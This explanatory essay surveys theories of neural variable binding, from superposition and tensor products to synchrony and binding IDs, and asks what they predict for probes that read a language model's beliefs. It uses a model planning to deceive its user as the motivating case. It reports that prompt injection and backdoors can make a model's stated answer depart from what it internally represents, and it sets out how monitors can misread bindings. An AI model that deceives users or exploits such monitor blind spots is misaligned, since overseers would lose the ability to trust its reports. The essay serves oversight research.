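# What research on neural variable binding predicts about monitoring a language model's beliefs

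## What is variable binding, and why would a belief monitor need it?

Variable binding links a thing to its attributes, or to its role in an event, so that a system can store the pairing and retrieve it later. Researchers studying brains or artificial neural networks have argued since the 1960s about how a network of simple units could do this. The question has recently become a practical one, because some researchers hope to monitor large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by reading a model's beliefs from the numbers inside it rather than relying on its written output, which may be misleading.

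A monitor may need to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". An overseer would want to know about the first immediately, but could probably tolerate the second. Both contain the same four concepts (model, user, plan and deceive), so a monitor that detects only which concepts are active would give the same result for each. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to present the problem for monitoring.

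Such a monitor lacks the binding. A *role* is a position in a structure, such as "the deceiver" or "the deceived", which linguists would call agent and patient. A *filler* is whatever occupies a role. One proposition binds the filler "model" to the role "deceiver", and the other binds "user" to that role. Attributes work the same way. "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." mentions two people and two countries, and only the binding distinguishes LivesIn(Alice, Laos) from LivesIn(Alice, Peru).

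In neuroscience, "binding problem" also refers to how the brain coordinates separate circuits and why experience feels unified. Feldman's review separates these problems from variable binding and from visual feature binding, which joins a colour to a shape. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, an otherwise critical reply, accepts this separation as sensible. The question about experience is irrelevant to monitoring.

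### Why adding up features is not enough

A neural network represents a concept as a vector, a list of numbers, and the obvious way to represent several concepts at once is to add their vectors. Suppose red is (1, 0, 0, 0), blue is (0, 1, 0, 0), square is (0, 0, 1, 0) and circle is (0, 0, 0, 1). Then:

- a red square and a blue circle: red + square + blue + circle = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- a blue square and a red circle: blue + square + red + circle = (1, 1, 1, 1)

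The collision happens with vectors of any length, including ones that a network has learned, because addition gives the same total in any order. Even a more sophisticated reader could not tell the two scenes apart, because its input is identical for both. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call this kind of representation a bag of features.

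The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named this failure the superposition catastrophe. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), he objected that the standard theory of the brain had no way to express relations between active cells. His later review, *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, retells an example that Frank Rosenblatt published in 1961. A visual system has four neurons: one fires for a triangle, one for a square, one for anything in the upper half of the scene and one for anything in the lower half. An output neuron is meant to detect a square in the upper half, so it fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. If the scene has a triangle in the upper half and a square in the lower half, all four neurons fire, and the output neuron wrongly signals a square in the upper half. People make the same kind of mistake when experimenters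 give them too little time to look.

One solution is to give every combination its own detector, such as a "red square" cell. Ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 cells instead of 20, which is manageable. But statements of the form "X does V to Y", with a thousand possible entities and a hundred verbs, would need about a hundred million. Von der Malsburg objects that the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons, and that a network cannot create a new cell on the spot for a combination it has just encountered. A general system therefore has to mark pairings in a way that works for new pairs, and theorists have proposed several ways to do this.

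Greff and colleagues went further and blamed the inability to bind flexibly for most of what neural networks could not yet do. That no longer describes language models well. Current models have little trouble saying where Alice lives and where Bob lives, so they must mark the pairing somehow. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), argued that a model attaches matching tags to an entity and its attribute. The catastrophe still matters for monitors, because a model may keep the pairing while the instrument that reads the model recovers only the names and places, not who lives where.

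### What there is to read inside a language model

A language model splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) worked with a model that has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. A passage of 20 tokens therefore produces 800 activations, or about four million numbers.

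Each token position has a *residual stream*, a running activation that every layer reads and then adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

*Attention* moves information between positions. At position *i*, an attention unit gives a weight A<sub>ij</sub> to each position *j* that it can see, takes a vector v<sub>j</sub> computed from the residual stream there, and forms the weighted sum

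r<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>j</sub>.

It then adds a transformed version of r<sub>i</sub> to the stream at position *i*. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. In "Alice lives in Laos", the activations at "Laos" can therefore contain information about Alice, but not the reverse, so a monitor that reads only the activations at "Alice" will not find the country there.

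Alice and Bob also appear at different positions, so the model doesn't have to combine all their features into one vector, as in the example of the red square and the blue circle. But *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the model predicts its next token from the last position alone. Any information the answer requires must therefore reach that position. If the question is where Alice lives, the model has to retrieve Laos rather than Peru.

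A *probe* is a small classifier or metric, separate from the model, that reads information from the model's activations. It has no access to the prompt. The simplest probes multiply activations by fixed weights, add up the results and check whether the sum passes a threshold. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to telling from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues detect names and attributes separately, then join them into propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

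A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual method, *patching*. During one run of the model, the experimenter overwrites some activations with ones saved from a run on a different input and sees how this affects the output.

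*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

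### What counts as a belief

For monitoring purposes, a belief is a proposition that the model represents and uses. This definition leaves open whether the model understands or experiences anything. Some critics deny that language models have beliefs even in this sense, arguing that they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses the goal of training with how a system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth, at least in some domains some of the time.

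They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The first is *accuracy*, which means that what a probe decodes should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. A probe can easily meet this criterion for the wrong reasons. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that scored well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that was only correlated with truth in the original data.

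*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict, and a method that works on two sentences should work on their conjunction. Coherence alone is too weak a test, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of truth. Models are also not always coherent. A model might call an event 60% likely and then refuse a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such inconsistencies are much rarer in the most capable models, according to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026).

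Herrmann and Levinstein use *uniformity* to mean that one decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. They admit that this requirement has more to do with what is useful to people decoding beliefs than with the nature of belief. They also cite weak evidence against it from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction in activation space that marks truth can differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

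The last criterion, *use*, is that the representation should help determine the model's output in the way a belief would. Patching and similar interventions provide some evidence about this, but nobody has a comprehensive test, because output depends on goals as well as beliefs. True beliefs help a model whether it aims to inform or to deceive. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) extends the criteria from belief to representations of emotion, where the evidence is strongest for use and uniformity has not been established.

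Herrmann and Levinstein meant their criteria for true-or-false labels on whole sentences, so applying them to bindings is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one. An accurate probe returns LivesIn(Alice, Laos) for a passage that says Alice lives in Laos. A coherent probe assigns the same roles to "the model deceived the user" and "the user was deceived by the model". Uniformity would mean that the method for pairing people with countries also pairs them with jobs, and use would mean that changing the stored pairing changes the model's answer.

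### Facts from the prompt and facts from training

In a single run, a language model can draw on its trained weights and the text in its prompt. It gets the Colosseum's location from the weights, but it gets Alice's country from the prompt and retains nothing about her after the conversation ends. Binding probes target facts from the prompt, like Alice's country. Feng and colleagues define their task as decoding the model's beliefs about an input passage, and they assume the model can already answer comprehension questions about that passage reliably.

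So a probe that returns LivesIn(Alice, Laos) shows how the model has understood a text. The text might be a novel or a lie, so whether the model accepts it as true of the world is a further question, closer to the one Herrmann and Levinstein asked. There is also a dispute about whether such a belief belongs to the underlying model, one instance of it with a particular prompt, or a persona it has adopted. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that beliefs shift as a model deliberates, which favours tracking instances in at least some cases. For Alice's country, the instance seems the only sensible choice, since the same weights with another prompt have no information about her.

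"The model plans to deceive the user" is a harder case than the Alice example. If the model forms such a plan during a run, the plan may not be stated in the prompt or stored as a fact in the weights. A probe that accurately decodes facts stated in a passage might still miss it.

### Three different errors

Suppose the passage is again "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." and the user asks where Alice lives. At least three things can go wrong.

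| Error | Model represents | Probe reports | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | Alice–Peru | Alice–Peru | Peru |
| Misreading | Alice–Laos | Alice–Peru | Laos |
| Unfaithful output | Alice–Laos | Alice–Laos | Peru |

In *misbinding*, the model itself represents the wrong pairing, much as a hurried viewer sees a square where the triangle was. Long contexts are a plausible place to look for it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models retrieve bound entities partly by position, and that the positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of a context, although two other mechanisms help compensate.

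*Misreading* is a probe error in which the model has the pairing right but the probe reports a different one. A readout can also miss the pairing altogether. Dawlah and colleagues found that one readout identified roles barely better than chance, even though the roles were clear in the full residual stream.

In *unfaithful output*, the model states a different pairing from the one it represents. Feng and colleagues found cases of this with prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in the input), backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training) and gender bias. The model's answers departed from the passage, while the decoded propositions stayed closer to it.

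A monitor has access only to the last two columns of the table, the probe's reading and the model's answer. It cannot detect misbinding from them, because the two agree. Misreading and unfaithful output both make the two disagree, and the monitor needs the passage to determine which is wrong. When the belief is the model's own plan, there is no passage to check.

Patching can help show whether a model uses a pairing it represents, but the result depends on which answer is tested. If the model represents Laos but outputs Peru, the pairing may not have influenced that answer, and a patching test would then suggest that the model does not use it. A fairer test would ask the model a question that gives it no reason to answer falsely, and check whether changing the pairing changes the answer.

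## How can a neural network bind variables?

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on the neural networks of the day, then called connectionist models. They compared two machines. The first writes symbols on a tape, and whenever a string such as "A&B" appears there, it writes "A". The rule works for any pair of symbols because the string "A&B" literally contains "A". The second is a network in which a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". The node has no parts, even though its label does, so the designer must wire up "C&D" separately.

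A network could instead use features that combine a filler with a role. "John loves Mary" becomes {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, which differs from the set for "Mary loves John". But this fails when there is a second fact, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" produces the same set of features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that a network would need roughly as many of them as a language has sentences. Similarly, if a passage describes two deceptions, a monitor with one detector for "model as deceiver" and another for "user as deceived" can't establish whether the model deceived the user.

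Their best-known argument concerns *systematicity*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system has this property automatically because it builds both thoughts from the same parts. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionists need to explain systematicity to have an adequate theory of thought, but if they explain it by building a symbol system out of neurons, they have no alternative to symbols.

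In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) rejected the premise, since connectionists had already made numerous attempts to represent structure. Paul Smolensky published the most explicit construction that same year, but the dispute continued. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally unclear whether the proposed models met the challenge, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, held that Smolensky's solution still failed. Smolensky's vectors encode symbolic trees, but on Fodor's view only the numbers in the network, and not the trees, have causal effects.

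An overseer can ignore most of this debate, because it makes little difference whether a model that binds correctly counts as a symbol system. Fodor's point about causes matters more, since a probe could also recover a structure that the model never uses.

The linguist Ray Jackendoff renewed the challenge in 2002 with four problems, and Gayler set out to answer them in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. The first is the number of bindings. By Gayler's informal count, the full linguistic structure of "The little star's beside a big star" has about 130 elements and 160 relations, and a listener must bind them all in the time it takes to understand the sentence. The second, the "problem of 2", is that the sentence has two stars but both use the same concept of a star. The third, the problem of variables, is that grammar rules have placeholders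 that must accept words never used in them before. The fourth is that the same structure must be able to exist in both working memory, which most models treat as current activity, and long-term memory, which they treat as connection strengths. Language models have a similar division between facts from the prompt and facts from training.

### A unit for every combination

The simplest scheme gives each combination of features its own unit, such as a "red square" cell. Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, imagine objects that vary along 32 dimensions (colour, size, shape and so on) with 16 possible values on each. A separate unit for every possible object would take 16<sup>32</sup> units, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

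They also show that conjunctive codes don't have to be this wasteful. With N objects, D dimensions and F values per dimension, there are (F<sup>D</sup>)<sup>N</sup> possible scenes. Units that are either on or off need at least the base-2 logarithm of that number to tell the scenes apart:

minimum units = N × D × log<sub>2</sub> F.

For four of their objects at once, this is 4 × 32 × 4 = 512. Cer and O'Reilly say this is a lower bound, which a real network might not reach.

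A network can save units by having each one cover several combinations, so that the pattern across units identifies the scene. Cer and O'Reilly call this coarse coding. Suppose a network has six units, for red, green, blue, square, circle and triangle, and a seventh that fires for a red circle, a green square *or* a blue triangle. The seventh unit fires when a red circle is beside a green square, but not when a red square is beside a green circle. It separates any two scenes that combine the same two colours and two shapes differently, as long as the objects in each scene differ in both colour and shape.

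A drawback is that the network has to learn which combinations to group, and Cer and O'Reilly accept that this takes substantial training. Their simulated networks generalised fairly well to new combinations. One that reordered three items made two errors on 138 new cases after training on a third of the possible cases. Another, which repeated sentences or converted them between active and passive, scored 84.2% on new sentences after training on 6.1% of the possibilities.

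Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, raise a different objection to conjunctive units. If one unit means "John as lover" and another means "John as beloved", the code doesn't show that both refer to the same John. If so, a probe trained to detect John only on sentences where he is the lover could miss him when he is the beloved.

### Tensor products

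Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, kept the idea of a unit for each combination but applied it to the numbers inside vectors, rather than to whole concepts. A role is a vector **r** and a filler is a vector **f**. Their tensor product **r** ⊗ **f** is a grid of numbers, in which the entry at row *p* and column *q* is r<sub>p</sub> × f<sub>q</sub>. To store several pairs, the network adds their grids:

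T = Σ<sub>j</sub> **r**<sub>j</sub> ⊗ **f**<sub>j</sub>.

Take "the model deceives the user". Let the fillers be model = (1, 0) and user = (0, 1), and the roles be deceiver = (1, 0) and deceived = (0, 1). Then:

```
deceiver ⊗ model     deceived ⊗ user      sum T
     1  0                 0  0             1  0
     0  0                 0  1             0  1
```

"The user deceives the model" gives a grid with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Unlike plain sums, the two grids differ.

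To find who the deceiver is, we multiply each row of T by the matching number in the deceiver vector and add the results. This gives 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) = (1, 0), which is the vector for the model.

The general result follows in two steps. Querying T with a role **r**<sub>i</sub> means taking the dot product of **r**<sub>i</sub> with the role side of every stored pair (multiply matching entries and add them up), which leaves each filler with a weight:

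**r**<sub>i</sub> · T = Σ<sub>j</sub> (**r**<sub>i</sub> · **r**<sub>j</sub>) **f**<sub>j</sub>.

If every role vector has length 1, then **r**<sub>i</sub> · **r**<sub>i</sub> = 1, and the correct filler separates from the rest:

**r**<sub>i</sub> · T = **f**<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> (**r**<sub>i</sub> · **r**<sub>j</sub>) **f**<sub>j</sub>.

The last sum is *crosstalk*, the noise that other stored pairs add. For arbitrary fillers, it vanishes only if the roles are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. Otherwise, the result also includes each wrong filler, weighted by the dot product of its role and the queried role.

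Suppose the network instead represents "deceived" as (0.6, 0.8). This vector still has length 1, but its dot product with "deceiver" is 0.6. The rows of T become (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and a query for the deceiver returns (1, 0.6), which is the model plus 0.6 of the user. A reader that picks the stronger filler still gets the right answer, but its margin has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. If further noise makes the user the stronger filler, the reader makes a *swap error*, reporting a filler that is in the passage but belongs to another role.

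Smolensky proves that recovery can still be exact if the roles are *linearly independent*, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. The reader has to query with a computed "unbinding vector" instead of the role itself. For the deceiver, this vector is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with "deceiver" is 1 and with "deceived" is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the query returns (1, 0.6) − 0.75 × (0, 0.8) = (1, 0), with no trace of the user.

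Computing the unbinding vector requires taking the other roles into account, and applying it amplifies any noise in T. With two roles at an angle θ, the vector has length 1/sin θ, which is 1.25 here but grows without limit as the roles converge. A probe trained on labelled examples might learn something close to an unbinding vector, so it could still work when roles overlap.

Even orthogonal roles do not solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem of two facts. Put "Alice deceives Bob" and "Carol deceives Dan" into one grid and the sum is

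deceiver ⊗ (Alice + Carol) + deceived ⊗ (Bob + Dan).

"Alice deceives Dan" and "Carol deceives Bob" add up to the same grid. Smolensky pointed out this ambiguity using pairs of letters. One solution is to make the roles more specific, so that Alice fills the role "deceiver of Bob", but this requires many more roles.

Queries also work in reverse, from filler to role. If the names serve as roles and Alice and Carol both live in Laos, querying with Laos returns the sum of the vectors for Alice and Carol. This is the correct result, but a probe designed to read out a single name would have to handle a blend of two.

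The main drawback is the grid's size. Binding a role of 1,000 numbers to a filler of 1,000 numbers takes a grid of a million numbers, and nesting one structure inside another multiplies the size again. The model that Feng and colleagues probed has activations of 5,120 numbers, which can hold a complete grid only if roles and fillers have at most about 71 numbers each.

Evidence that brains add up role-filler pairs in this way is mixed. Pérez-Guevara (2017), in *Neural bases of variable binding in symbolic representations*, scanned people as they read or heard made-up two-syllable words, and tested whether the brain activity for a word was the sum of the activity for its syllables. The results favoured addition in Broca's area, a region involved in language, but went against it in a region that specialises in written words.

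For language models the evidence is stronger. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether networks arrive at tensor products without anyone designing them to. They fitted the equation

W(Σ<sub>i</sub> **f**<sub>i</sub> ⊗ **r**<sub>i</sub>) + **b**

to a network's internal vectors, where the matrix W and the vector **b** reshape the grid into a vector of the right length. They then replaced the network's own vectors with the equation's output and checked whether its behaviour changed. It changed little, and they report such structure in all seven language models they examined, among them GPT-OSS-20b and Llama-3.1-8b.

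They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This partly answers Fodor's objection, because changing the role changed what the network did. The equation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, although its training data had included the word only in other roles. This is hard to explain if the network has a separate feature for every combination of word and role.

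### Vector symbolic architectures

Gayler answered Jackendoff by keeping Smolensky's multiplication but avoiding the growth in size. In a *vector symbolic architecture*, the product of two vectors is another vector of the same length. The multiplication has what *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) calls an "approximate inverse", an operation that takes the product and one of the two original vectors and returns a vector correlated with the other.

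Tony Plate's *holographic reduced representations* are one example. They compress the grid by adding up its entries along the diagonals. For vectors **a** and **b** with *n* numbers each, entry *k* of the product is

c<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> b<sub>k−j</sub>,

where the subscripts wrap around at *n*. The n² entries of the grid become *n* sums. Holyoak and Hummel object that many different grids produce the same sums, so the compressed vector doesn't determine which bindings went into it. In practice, a system compares the noisy result with a list of known vectors and picks the closest, a step called clean-up.

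Gayler's own scheme is easier to work by hand. It multiplies vectors entry by entry. If every entry is 1 or −1, each vector is its own inverse. Take these four vectors:

- deceiver = (1, 1, 1, −1) and model = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- deceived = (1, −1, 1, 1) and user = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Multiplying each role by its filler gives (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), and their sum is T = (2, 2, 0, 0). T stores both facts in four numbers, whereas a tensor product would need sixteen. Multiplying T by "deceiver" gives (2, 2, 0, 0) again. This is a poor copy of "model", but its dot product with "model" is 4 and with "user" is 0, so clean-up picks "model".

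Now add a third concept to the list of known vectors, bank = (1, 1, 1, 1). Its dot product with the noisy result is also 4, so clean-up can't choose between the model and a bank that the sentence never mentioned. Vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries make such ties very unlikely, but the kind of error is informative. Here the formula for recovery is

**r**<sub>i</sub> ∗ T = **f**<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> **r**<sub>i</sub> ∗ **r**<sub>j</sub> ∗ **f**<sub>j</sub>,

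where ∗ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In a tensor product, the crosstalk consists of the other fillers themselves, faint but intact. Here the two roles scramble each of the other fillers, and the result may resemble something absent from the passage. If two roles are similar, though, **r**<sub>i</sub> ∗ **r**<sub>j</sub> is mostly 1s, the scrambling is slight and the wrong filler shows through again.

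Gayler responds to Jackendoff's challenges. Large numbers of bindings are manageable because binding takes one pass of multiplication, whether or not the combination is familiar. Multiplying by a variable retrieves its value, and the variable can be any vector, including one that stands for a whole structure. Working memory and long-term memory can use the same format because items and relations are all vectors of the same length.

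The problem of 2 takes more work, because the obvious encoding fails:

(little ∗ star) + (red ∗ star) = (little + red) ∗ star.

The sum is the same for a little star and a red star as for a single little red star. Gayler's remedy is to compute an identifying vector for each object by shuffling the entries of its description, then multiply the description by that vector. Two objects with identical descriptions still get identical vectors. Gayler finds this reasonable, though it might be a problem for someone who wants to count identical stars.

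Gayler acknowledged that no available system could yet build such structures freely from its input, and thought that good performance would have to come from design rather than training. His view of training looks too pessimistic after McCoy and colleagues' results. But those results cannot show which scheme the models learned. Summing a grid along its diagonals is a linear transformation of the grid, and so is keeping only the main diagonal, as entry-by-entry multiplication does. The adjustable matrix W could therefore include either transformation, and a good fit would be equally compatible with a compressed product and a full one.

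### Binding by timing

Christoph von der Malsburg proposed a different solution, in which neurons represent a binding by firing at the same time. For "John loves Mary", the units for John fire together with the units for "lover", and the units for Mary fire together with the units for "beloved" at a different moment in the cycle. For "Mary loves John", the same units fire, but Mary's fire with those for "lover" and John's with those for "beloved".

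Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde used synchronized firing to apply rules, such as the rule that whoever receives something then owns it. A link from the "recipient" unit of *give* to the "owner" unit of *own* passes the timing along, so if the unit for Mary fires in step with "recipient", it soon fires in step with "owner" as well. The link isn't specific to Mary, so it works for anyone. The number of separate bindings is small, because only so many distinct moments fit into a cycle.

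John Hummel and Keith Holyoak's model LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies) adds features of meaning that different concepts share, and a long-term store. Holyoak and Hummel illustrate it with the rule "whatever is the input is also the output", which they write as input(X) and output(X), where X is a unit with no meaning of its own. They then give LISA a new fact, input(1):

1. The units for "input" and "1" fire together, and this activates "input" in the rule.
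2. The rule's "input" unit activates X, which is now firing at the same time as "1", so a connection forms between X and "1".
3. The rule's second half fires, with "output" in step with X, and X activates "1" through the new connection.
4. Nothing in the new fact corresponds to "output", so LISA creates a unit for it and joins it to "1". The result is output(1).

LISA made the same inference for "flower" and "Mary", which shared no features with X. Holyoak and Hummel acknowledge that they supplied the concepts "input" and "output" themselves and could not yet fully explain where a learner would get them.

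Holyoak and Hummel argue for synchrony because binding should not change the things it binds. In a tensor product, the similarity of two bindings (the cosine of the angle between them) is the similarity of their roles multiplied by the similarity of their fillers. If "run" and "eat" have zero similarity, so do the grids for "John runs" and "John eats", even though both are about John. Reversing every sign in both the role and the filler gives the original grid, since (−**r**) ⊗ (−**f**) = **r** ⊗ **f**. With synchrony, the same units represent John in every sentence, and only their timing differs. Holyoak and Hummel also cite recordings of synchronous firing in the visual and frontal cortex.

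Cer and O'Reilly raise three objections to binding by synchrony. First, it is transient, so no record of the binding remains when the firing stops. Second, it is hard to decode. Suppose someone must press the left button for a red triangle with a blue square, and the right button for a blue triangle with a red square. A neuron that adds up its inputs over the cycle receives the same total in both cases, and giving it a preference for "red triangle" would bring back the conjunctive units that synchrony was supposed to avoid. Third, it is fragile, because a small timing error would pair features at random. Yet people who are drunk or have brain injuries tend to get gradually worse at everything, rather than failing at binding first. Cer and O'Reilly add that the synchrony in the supporting recordings appears only after averaging over many trials, and may be a by-product of something else.

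Holyoak and Hummel accept the point about transience. They say long-term memory needs a second, conjunctive code, and LISA has one. Cer and O'Reilly reply that if a brain needs an efficient conjunctive code anyway, it is unclear what synchrony adds. The remaining argument for synchrony is generalisation, where later evidence has favoured Cer and O'Reilly. Holyoak and Hummel's example of a network that fails to generalise is a story model from 1992. After training on a million short texts, it was given a text in which George decided to go to the airport, and it typically output that he drove to the restaurant or the beach. No current language model would have trouble with this. Either networks without variable binding can generalise better than Holyoak and Hummel thought, or language models have learned to bind variables. McCoy and colleagues' findings favour the second explanation.

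A language model can't use literal synchrony, because its activations have no firing times. But binding only requires a tag that marks what belongs together without altering the content, and the tag doesn't have to be timing. Holyoak and Hummel note that many tags would work in principle, and mention a network that used imaginary numbers. They chose timing because it was the only proposal that seemed plausible for neurons. A language model can put a tag in the activation itself, and Feng and Steinhardt argued that language models do this.

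### Slots and pointers

A computer binds a variable by putting its value in a known place. A network can do the same by giving each role its own pool of units and copying the filler's pattern into that pool. Smolensky showed that such slots are tensor products in which each role vector has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. These vectors are orthogonal, so there is no crosstalk. However, *n* slots can hold only *n* fillers, and any others must be left out.

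Cer and O'Reilly assign slots to the prefrontal cortex, where columns of neurons that they call stripes can hold a pattern after the input has gone. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, act as gates that determine when each stripe takes in something new. In one simulation, each stripe held one speech sound in a sequence. After training on about 10% of the possible sequences, the model could retain most of the others. This worked partly because languages have few speech sounds, so every stripe could represent all of them. A slot for any possible person or country would need more capacity.

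A network needs less of this duplication if a role's slot stores a *pointer*, which is the address of the filler, instead of the filler itself. Trent Kriete, Randall O'Reilly and colleagues built such a model in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2013). To answer "who is the agent?", the network reads the address in the agent slot, and the basal ganglia open the gate of the stripe at that address. The gating works the same way whatever the stripe contains, so the model can handle fillers it has never seen in that role. Kriete and colleagues describe this as an approximation to symbol processing, with some of the limitations that people have.

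Probing such a system could easily give misleading results. A probe for "Alice" in the agent slot will find only an address, even though the network can answer questions about the agent correctly. The neural blackboard architecture, which Pérez-Guevara compares with tensor products, binds two groups of neurons by temporarily opening a connection between them. The pairing is stored in where activity *could* flow, so a snapshot of the activity might not show it at all. The nearest equivalent in a language model is perhaps the pattern of attention.

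### The failure each scheme predicts

The schemes fail in different ways, so the errors of a model or a probe are some evidence of which scheme the model uses. This evidence is not decisive, because a swap error could come from overlapping roles, a timing slip or a wrong address. In the table, "stated" means the prediction appears in the named work, and "derived" means it follows from the scheme's mathematics or wiring. None of the older works tested its prediction by probing a language model.

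| Scheme | Predicted failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated conjunctive units | The network cannot store a pairing that has no unit | Stated by Cer and O'Reilly |
| Dedicated conjunctive units | A probe for a filler in one role misses it in another | Derived from Holyoak and Hummel's objection |
| Coarse-coded units | Pairings far from the training examples share a pattern and become confused | Derived |
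| Tensor product with overlapping roles | Other fillers from the same passage intrude, in proportion to the overlap | Stated by Smolensky |
| Tensor product with two facts that share roles | The fillers of the two facts become interchangeable, even with orthogonal roles | Stated by Smolensky for pairs of letters |
| Vector symbolic architecture | The filler comes back blurred, and clean-up may pick something absent from the passage | Derived |
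| Synchrony | A timing slip pairs features at random, and the binding disappears when firing stops | Stated by Cer and O'Reilly |
| Slots | Items beyond the number of slots are lost, while the rest stay exact | Stated by Smolensky |
| Pointers | A wrong address returns another slot's filler, complete and without blur | Derived |
| Blackboard circuits | A probe that reads only activity misses the pairing until a query sends activity through the connection | Derived |

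## How do language models bind entities?

Transformers learn whatever binding they do while predicting text, and nobody designed them to use any of the schemes above. Researchers have therefore had to look for the mechanism by editing activations and seeing which facts change. In the best-supported account, a model attaches matching tags to an entity and its attribute, and the tags mostly record the order in which things appear in the text.

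### Binding IDs

For most of the tests in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt gave the model LLaMA-30b passages stating, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. They then asked which city one of the two lived in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract number, a *binding ID*, and adds a vector for that number to the vector for the word:

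- "Alice" = **f**(Alice) + **b**<sub>E</sub>(0) and "France" = **f**(France) + **b**<sub>A</sub>(0)
- "Bob" = **f**(Bob) + **b**<sub>E</sub>(1) and "Thailand" = **f**(Thailand) + **b**<sub>A</sub>(1)

Here **f** is the word vector and **b** is the binding vector. Entities and attributes have different binding vectors for the same ID, and the model must have learned which ones match. To find Bob's country, it selects the attribute whose ID matches his.

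If this is right, activations with the same ID should be interchangeable between passages. The experimenters overwrote the activation at "France" with the activation at the first country in another passage. The model then placed Alice in the new country, as expected if both activations had ID 0.

Position in the passage should also not matter. These models apply position information inside attention at every layer, so an experimenter can change where a token appears to be without changing its activation. Swapping the apparent positions of the two countries hardly changed the answers. The answers were slightly biased toward whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there, and Feng and Steinhardt corrected for this when scoring.

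The most direct test exchanges the binding vectors and leaves the words alone. Nobody can observe **b**<sub>A</sub>(0) by itself, because it always comes added to a word. But the mean activation at the second country over many passages, minus the mean at the first country, cancels the word vectors and leaves

Δ = **b**<sub>A</sub>(1) − **b**<sub>A</sub>(0).

Adding Δ to the activation at "France" gives **f**(France) + **b**<sub>A</sub>(1), which matches Bob. Subtracting Δ from the activation at "Thailand" makes it match Alice. The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against the original passage.

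| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' binding vectors | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's binding vectors | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

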